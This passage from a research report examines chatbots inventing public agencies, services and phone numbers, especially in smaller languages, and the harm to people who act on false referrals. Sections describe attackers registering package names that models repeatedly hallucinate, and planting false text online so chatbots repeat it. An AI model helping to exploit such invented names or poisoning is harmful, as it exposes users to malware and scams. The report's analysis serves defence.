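2. Reduce the name to its base form, for example from *Skatteverkets* to Skatteverket, or from *Maahanmuuttovirastosta* to Maahanmuuttovirasto.
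3. Compare it with the names in the register, along with their abbreviations, common spellings and translations.
4. Check whether the body exists now, existed earlier or has yet to start work.
5. Compare the body's task with the one in the answer.

If the software skips a step, it can reject a real body or accept a wrong answer.

| In the answer | Simple search of the current register | What the software also needs |
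|---|---|---|
| Decisions from "Maahanmuuttovirastosta" | Not found | Finnish case endings |
| "Swedish Enforcement Authority" | Not found | The official English names |
| "Myndigheten för samhällsskydd och beredskap" | Not found | Former names and dates |
| "Budget- och skuldrådgivningen" in a municipality | Not found | Lists of municipal services |
| Housing allowance from "Skatteverket" | Found | A description of each body's task |
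| "Skuldrådgivningsverket" | Not found | Nothing, since the name is invented |

Sweden's civil contingencies agency, Myndigheten för samhällsskydd och beredskap (MSB), became Myndigheten för civilt försvar at the start of 2026. A chatbot whose training text ends in 2025 will still use the old name. If the software searches only for current names, it will flag MSB as invented, although the agency used that name for years. If the developer downloaded the register in 2025 and never updated it, the software will instead accept the old name and flag the correct new one.

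To avoid both errors, the developer needs a dated record of each name and its successor. For example, Krisberedskapsmyndigheten was succeeded by MSB, which was succeeded by Myndigheten för civilt försvar. The chatbot could then replace the old name with the current one, which is more useful than a warning.

Such details affected the results of Churilov's study. Its earlier versions checked package names against lists from 2025. When Churilov repeated the check against the live registries in November 2026 and corrected for naming differences, every model's invention rate fell by about a fifth. The list of names that all five models had supposedly invented shrank from 127 to 104. Twenty-six of the original names were correct, but the name programmers write in their code differed from the one in the registry, much as "MSB" differs from the agency's full name.

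Churilov also guarded against technical failures by counting a name as absent only if it was missing from two separate sources in two rounds of checks at least twelve hours apart. If the sources disagreed or a server didn't respond properly, Churilov counted the name as unknown. Software that checks agencies should also distinguish absent names from unknown ones, because otherwise a few minutes of technical failure at the register could make every Swedish agency look invented.

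Approximate matching can recognize a misspelled name, but it needs particular care with compounds. Livsmedelsverket, the food agency, and Läkemedelsverket, the medicines agency, differ by only three letters. Software that accepts any name resembling a real one may also accept an invented Konsumentmyndigheten because Konsumentverket exists. It is better to suggest the nearest real name and then check whether that body performs the task.

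A name in a register can still be wrong. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the package names their detector flagged were already in the registry as poor imitations of well-known packages. Anyone can register a package, but only the state can create a state agency, so official registers should not fill up with imitations. But they contain many real agencies that a chatbot could recommend for the wrong task.

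Registers of state agencies also leave out much of what people ask about, including benefit programmes and helplines. A municipal office, such as one that gives debt advice, may appear only on the municipality's website. A name's absence from the register is therefore strong evidence that a national agency was invented, but weak evidence that a local service was. To check programmes, the developer would need another list, such as the benefits set out in law.

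### How much does web search help?

Many current assistants can search the web before they answer. We found no study that counts invented institutions with and without search, so we don't know how much search reduces them. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, on Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors. It found 729 of the 904 errors (about 81%), but also flagged 16% of the names and other details they had left unchanged. Assistants have improved since then, but the result shows that web access doesn't guarantee a correct check.

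Search may matter more in languages where the model knows less. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares answers with Google results. In lower-resource languages such as Arabic, switching to GPT-4o improved some detection methods only marginally but substantially improved those that used Google. The South African results are consistent with this, since the supplied facts improved Gemma's score for wrong organisations and people by 19 points in the lower-resource languages and by 9 in English.

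Finding the right page doesn't remove every error. The models that Thoresen and Smart tested seemed to make mistakes in Icelandic even when they were given the answer. A chatbot could find the municipality's page on debt advice and then describe the service as a national agency.

The choice of search terms is also likely to matter. If the assistant searches for "Skuldrådgivningsverket", a name the model has invented, the nearest results may look similar enough to seem to confirm it. A search for free debt advice in Sweden should lead to the municipalities instead. An assistant may also skip the search if the question seems easy, and a question about debt and Swedish agencies contains nothing unfamiliar.

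### How many alarms would be right?

Even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms if invented names are rare. Suppose a chatbot names 1,000 institutions, of which 80 are invented, and a detector catches 80% of the invented names but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. It catches 64 invented names, misses 16, and flags 92 of the 920 real ones, so 64 of its 156 flags (41%) are correct.

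These rates are only an illustration, but the detector is slightly better than the best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long answers. The table shows the same detector's results with fewer or more invented names.

| Invented names per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 92 | 41% |
| 240 | 192 | 48 | 76 | 72% |

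If models invent more institutions in Icelandic than in English, a detector that works equally well in both languages will be right more often when it flags a name in Icelandic, but it will also miss more invented names there. A stable AUC across languages therefore doesn't mean that users are equally safe in each.

False alarms may also be more common for small agencies. Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare names much like non-existent ones, so a detector based on the model's own uncertainty may wrongly flag Fastighetsmäklarinspektionen far more often than Skatteverket. People asking about small agencies would then lose correct answers most often.

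Looking up every name first would remove many of these false alarms. Suppose the register and its supporting lists confirm 850 of the 920 real names and none of the 80 invented ones. That leaves 150 names to check. At the same rates, the detector would flag 64 of the invented names and 7 of the 70 remaining real ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right. In practice the share would probably be lower, because the remaining real names would tend to be obscure.

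The detector would still miss 16 invented names. A cautious developer could instead withhold all 150 unconfirmed names, which would keep users from seeing any of the invented names in this example but would also hide 70 real institutions. That may be acceptable for a public service if the chatbot gives a general referral instead.

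## What happens to people sent to an institution that does not exist

No detector will catch every invented name, so some will reach people who act on them. The woman in Sweden who can't pay her bills may search the web for Skuldrådgivningsverket, find no such agency and lose only a few minutes. The results may also lead her to her municipality's debt adviser. The risk is greater if the chatbot also gave her an email address or telephone number, because she can then write or call without searching first.

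There is no documented case of someone being sent to an invented institution in a smaller language. Most of the evidence comes from false referrals to real organisations, which gave the wrong contact details or named an organisation that doesn't handle the task. These cases show how a false referral can affect someone, but not how often invented institutions have the same effect.

### Following a false referral

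People sent to an institution that does not exist first lose time looking for it. Several students at Aarhus University in Denmark contacted the library because they couldn't find articles that ChatGPT had invented, according to Omnibus' *AU professor warns*. People looking for an invented institution may have no one like a librarian to ask.

OpenCage, a company that converts addresses into map coordinates, had a similar problem. The Decoder describes a "steady flow" of new users who came from ChatGPT, tried the service briefly and left. After contacting some of them, OpenCage discovered that ChatGPT was giving people a script that tried to look up telephone numbers through OpenCage's servers. More recently, ChatGPT sent people with technical problems to 404 Media, a news outlet. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* reports that the outlet's staff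 had received dozens of messages that seemed AI-generated.

Both organisations could notice the error because misdirected people signed up for the service or sent messages. Skuldrådgivningsverket does not exist, so it has no staff to notice when people try to reach it. Invented institutions are therefore probably under-represented among the reported cases.

A missed deadline can be much more expensive. Inland Fireworks, the Australian firm that received a false email address for a tribunal, wanted to challenge the seizure of fireworks worth 80,000 Australian dollars. It emailed its application a day before the deadline and got no notice that delivery had failed. The tribunal refused to extend the deadline, and the firm must pay to have the fireworks destroyed, at a cost Bureau of AI puts at more than 100,000 dollars.

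Someone who appeals against a decision about a benefit could miss the deadline if they send the letter to an invented authority. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act normally allows three weeks for an appeal. If the letter goes to the wrong real authority, an official there can forward it or tell the sender about the mistake, but no one receives a letter to an authority that doesn't exist.

False contact details can also lead people to a stranger. *'AI gave me your number'* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes a person who received calls for more than a month from people who had found the number through Google's AI. Some wanted legal advice, and others had locked themselves out of their homes. In Spain, people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses contacted an engineer at least eight times in three months, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone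 number*.

The nuisance to the people who own these phone numbers is documented. Callers probably also revealed private matters to them, although this is not documented. Someone who wants legal advice or medicine often begins by explaining the problem, and a person with debts might send a stranger payslips and letters from creditors.

Giving up is the hardest harm to document, because people who stop looking for help seldom tell anyone. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) argues that hundreds of small errors could make voting seem so complicated that people don't bother. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how models handle mental health crises, warns that a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen distress and erode trust. Both claims are informed judgements rather than measurements of what users did next.

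### Services and numbers that models made up

The clearest documented case of an invented public service comes from a test in English. Testers got an answer from Meta's Llama 2 that Californians could vote by text message, with a credible, detailed description of a service called "Vote by Text", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024). This public programme never existed, so it counts as an invented institution. A voter who believed the answer could have lost their vote, but no voter is known to have relied on it. Meta replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, although the public could use it through websites such as Poe.

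Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, made a related error when reporters at Futurism posed as people considering suicide. It often gave them the former name of the American crisis line with a false telephone number, sometimes one with too many digits. One of the false numbers led to an automated error message. After the reporters contacted Amazon, Rufus frequently gave the correct line.

A false telephone number is harder to recognise when it has the right number of digits. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models respond to people whose rights are at risk, includes a case from Bangladesh in which six models each gave a telephone number for Ain o Salish Kendra, a legal aid and human rights organisation. None of the six numbers was on the organisation's current list. Some may once have been valid. None of the models expressed doubt about the number it gave.

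Wrong numbers are also common for large companies. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, tested seven models on companies' customer service numbers, using 178 questions. It reports that 64% of the numbers matched the company's own page. But it also reports 68% accuracy for the least accurate model, and the overall figure can't be lower than that if both were calculated the same way. The 36% may include questions for which the models gave no number.

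### A test of voting advice

The best recent figures on errors in answers to everyday civic questions concern the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions.

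In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, or about two in five of the faulty ones, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Innovating for the Public Good found wrong or outdated information in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

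One of Claude's answers gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar.

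These figures are only weak evidence about invented institutions, because the errors concern real elections and most of the questions were in English, about a country with an enormous amount of text. The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in three states. The chatbots gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. We can't tell from this whether they were more cautious in Spanish or just failed more often. Only 15% of the official pages cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so a voter who wanted to check an answer would often have had to read English.

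### Who is most exposed

Someone who has lived in Sweden all her life may wonder why she has never heard of Skuldrådgivningsverket. A person who arrived last year has no reason to be suspicious, since most Swedish agencies are new to them. The newcomer may also find it harder to read official websites or explain the problem by telephone.

A local adviser could correct the mistake, but not everyone has one. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which evaluates AI in emergencies, notes that community organisations are sometimes the only support for immigrants and refugees with limited English. In one *HEARSAYBENCH* scenario, a Filipina worker in Saudi Arabia wants to leave the employer her visa depends on, and none of the 43 contacts in her phone can help. A false referral would harm her more than it would harm someone with a lawyer in the family.

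People in crisis have less time to check an answer, and checking may not be safe. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) tested four chatbots on questions about partners who use technology to monitor or harass someone. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were built for victims of partner violence. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. For example, GPT-4o suggested a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, but a VPN hides internet traffic from outsiders, not from software on the phone.

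That study did not count false referrals, and the models are old. But it shows that people in danger can get poor advice even in English and from specialised tools. Many of them can't easily turn to an organisation instead, because their partner controls what they do. In a survey of 114 people who had experienced such abuse, some found the answers too long or hard to follow.

Court cases offer some evidence about people without professional help. Riana Pfefferkorn, whose analysis Willison (2025) quotes, found that people without a lawyer account for most of the US cases in which a party filed material that an AI had invented. To tell whether they are more likely to make this mistake, we would need to know how many people with and without lawyers use AI. Still, someone who can't afford a lawyer has more reason to rely on a chatbot and fewer ways to find its errors.

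### How others could exploit an invented name

A name that a model invents repeatedly is predictable, so someone else can claim it. The best evidence comes from software packages. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. The code referred to packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these references (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names.

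The team reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. An attacker could register such a name and publish harmful code under it, which programmers who followed the model's advice would then install. The five newer models that Churilov tested invented a much smaller share of names, but they still had 104 inventions in common, and an attacker needs only a few names that many people receive.

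An attacker may be able to register a web address that looks like it belongs to an invented Swedish agency. How easy this is depends partly on the country. Britain reserves addresses ending in gov.uk for public bodies, so readers can recognise an official site by its ending. Most Swedish agencies use ordinary .se addresses, which anyone can register. A fake site for an invented agency would also have no real site competing with it in search results.

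Fraudsters may not often set up websites under the names of agencies that chatbots invent. A visitor to such a site might notice something odd, whereas a programmer may install a fake software package without looking at it. In a small country, few people would be given any one invented name, so claiming it would be less profitable. It is unknown whether anyone has tried this. A state could make the fraud harder by giving all its agencies' web addresses a common ending, and a developer could let the chatbot link only to addresses in an official register.

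Criminals already use false phone numbers in this way. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support through Google and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, and he lost money to a scammer. Cuthbertson also reports "poisoning" attacks, which generally involve planting false text where a chatbot will find it. The risk is greater when chatbots draw on unofficial pages. In Seer Interactive's test, 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, where scammers may be able to post numbers.

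### How inventions enter the record

An invented name can also spread if someone copies it into a document that other people trust. Several governments have published invented sources, and Rest of World describes the cases in the table. No documented case involves an invented agency.

| Document | What was wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 6 of its 67 sources were invented | The government withdrew it after 17 days |
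| Two reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Invented sources; 26 of 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect | ENISA admitted the errors |
| Deloitte's 526-page health report for a Canadian province, Newfoundland and Labrador | Fake citations | Deloitte corrected and reissued it |
| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department | False references | Deloitte reissued it and refunded 290,000 of the 440,000 dollars it had charged |

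Some of the academic journals in the South African policy did not exist either, and an invented journal is closer to an invented institution. All these documents went through organisations with money and staff to check them. A small municipality using a chatbot to write a leaflet about debt advice probably has fewer people who could catch a false name.

Chatbots can then repeat what they find online. Researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden tested this by inventing an eye disease, "bixonimania", and publishing fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then presented it as real, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*. The researchers planted that falsehood, but a model can produce Skuldrådgivningsverket even when no false text about it exists. The two errors could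 form a loop in which one model invents an agency, someone publishes the name, and another model finds it or learns it in training.

Correction may be slower in a smaller language because each page makes up a larger share of what is written on a subject. Suppose there are 999 accurate pages about debt advice in Britain and nine about debt advice in Iceland. One false page would make up 0.1% of the British pages but 10% of the Icelandic ones. There are also fewer readers to notice the error and fewer journalists to write about it. Official information can be patchy even in a rich country. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge* describes the country's sources of health knowledge as uneven in quality and scattered among many publishers.

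Having so little text in a language could also make these errors easier to correct. One clear page from the Icelandic government would make up a large share of the text on the subject, and a chatbot that searches the web could find it the same day. A model without search would keep the error until its developer retrained it. Nobody has measured how long such corrections take in languages of different sizes.

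### How many people check?

The damage depends heavily on whether people check the name of the institution before acting on it. Suppose 80 people are each given an invented name. If three in four look it up first, and all of them discover the error, the other 20 will act on a false name. If only one in four looks it up, 60 will.

We found no figure for how often people check whether an agency named by a chatbot exists. The nearest evidence is a poll, reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, of American voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. In it, 43% said they would use AI to check facts. This measures only intentions, but it suggests that some people would check a chatbot's answer by asking a chatbot. The man who asked about Facebook's telephone number did try to verify it, but he asked the wrong source.

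Asking the chatbot again would sometimes reveal the mistake, but Jung and Gonen found that the wording of the question matters. The woman with the debts would do better to ask "Does Skuldrådgivningsverket exist?" than "Where is its office?" Checking an official website or calling her municipality would be safer still.

An invented agency is also easier to detect than many other errors. A search for its name will often find nothing, whereas a false deadline for a real agency looks normal until someone compares it with the official one. This is a reason to expect an invented name to do less harm than a wrong date or email address.

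Without a chatbot, people often wouldn't get good advice either. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. The Norwegian Directorate of Health says people turn to AI assistants because they are easily available, anonymous and quick. Someone ashamed of their debts may ask a chatbot a question they would not ask an official. But the directorate also says users have little opportunity to judge the quality of the answers.

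Some evidence suggests that fallible chatbots can still inform people well. The British government's AI Security Institute found that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election, and that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. British politics is a favourable subject, however, because models are trained on a great deal of English text about it. People could also learn more on average while a few are seriously harmed, for example by missing a deadline.

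In Australian employment disputes, AI helped one worker win a landmark case and cost another 1,230 dollars, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. The Fair Work Commission, which hears such disputes, did not ban AI. Since 20 October 2026, people who use generative AI to prepare documents for the commission have had to say so and check that the material is accurate.

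An answer with an invented name can still be useful. If the woman didn't know that free debt advice existed, the name Skuldrådgivningsverket (roughly "Debt Advice Agency") would at least give her something to search for, and she might find the municipal service. But she may stop searching if the chatbot also gives her false details, such as a wrong telephone number.
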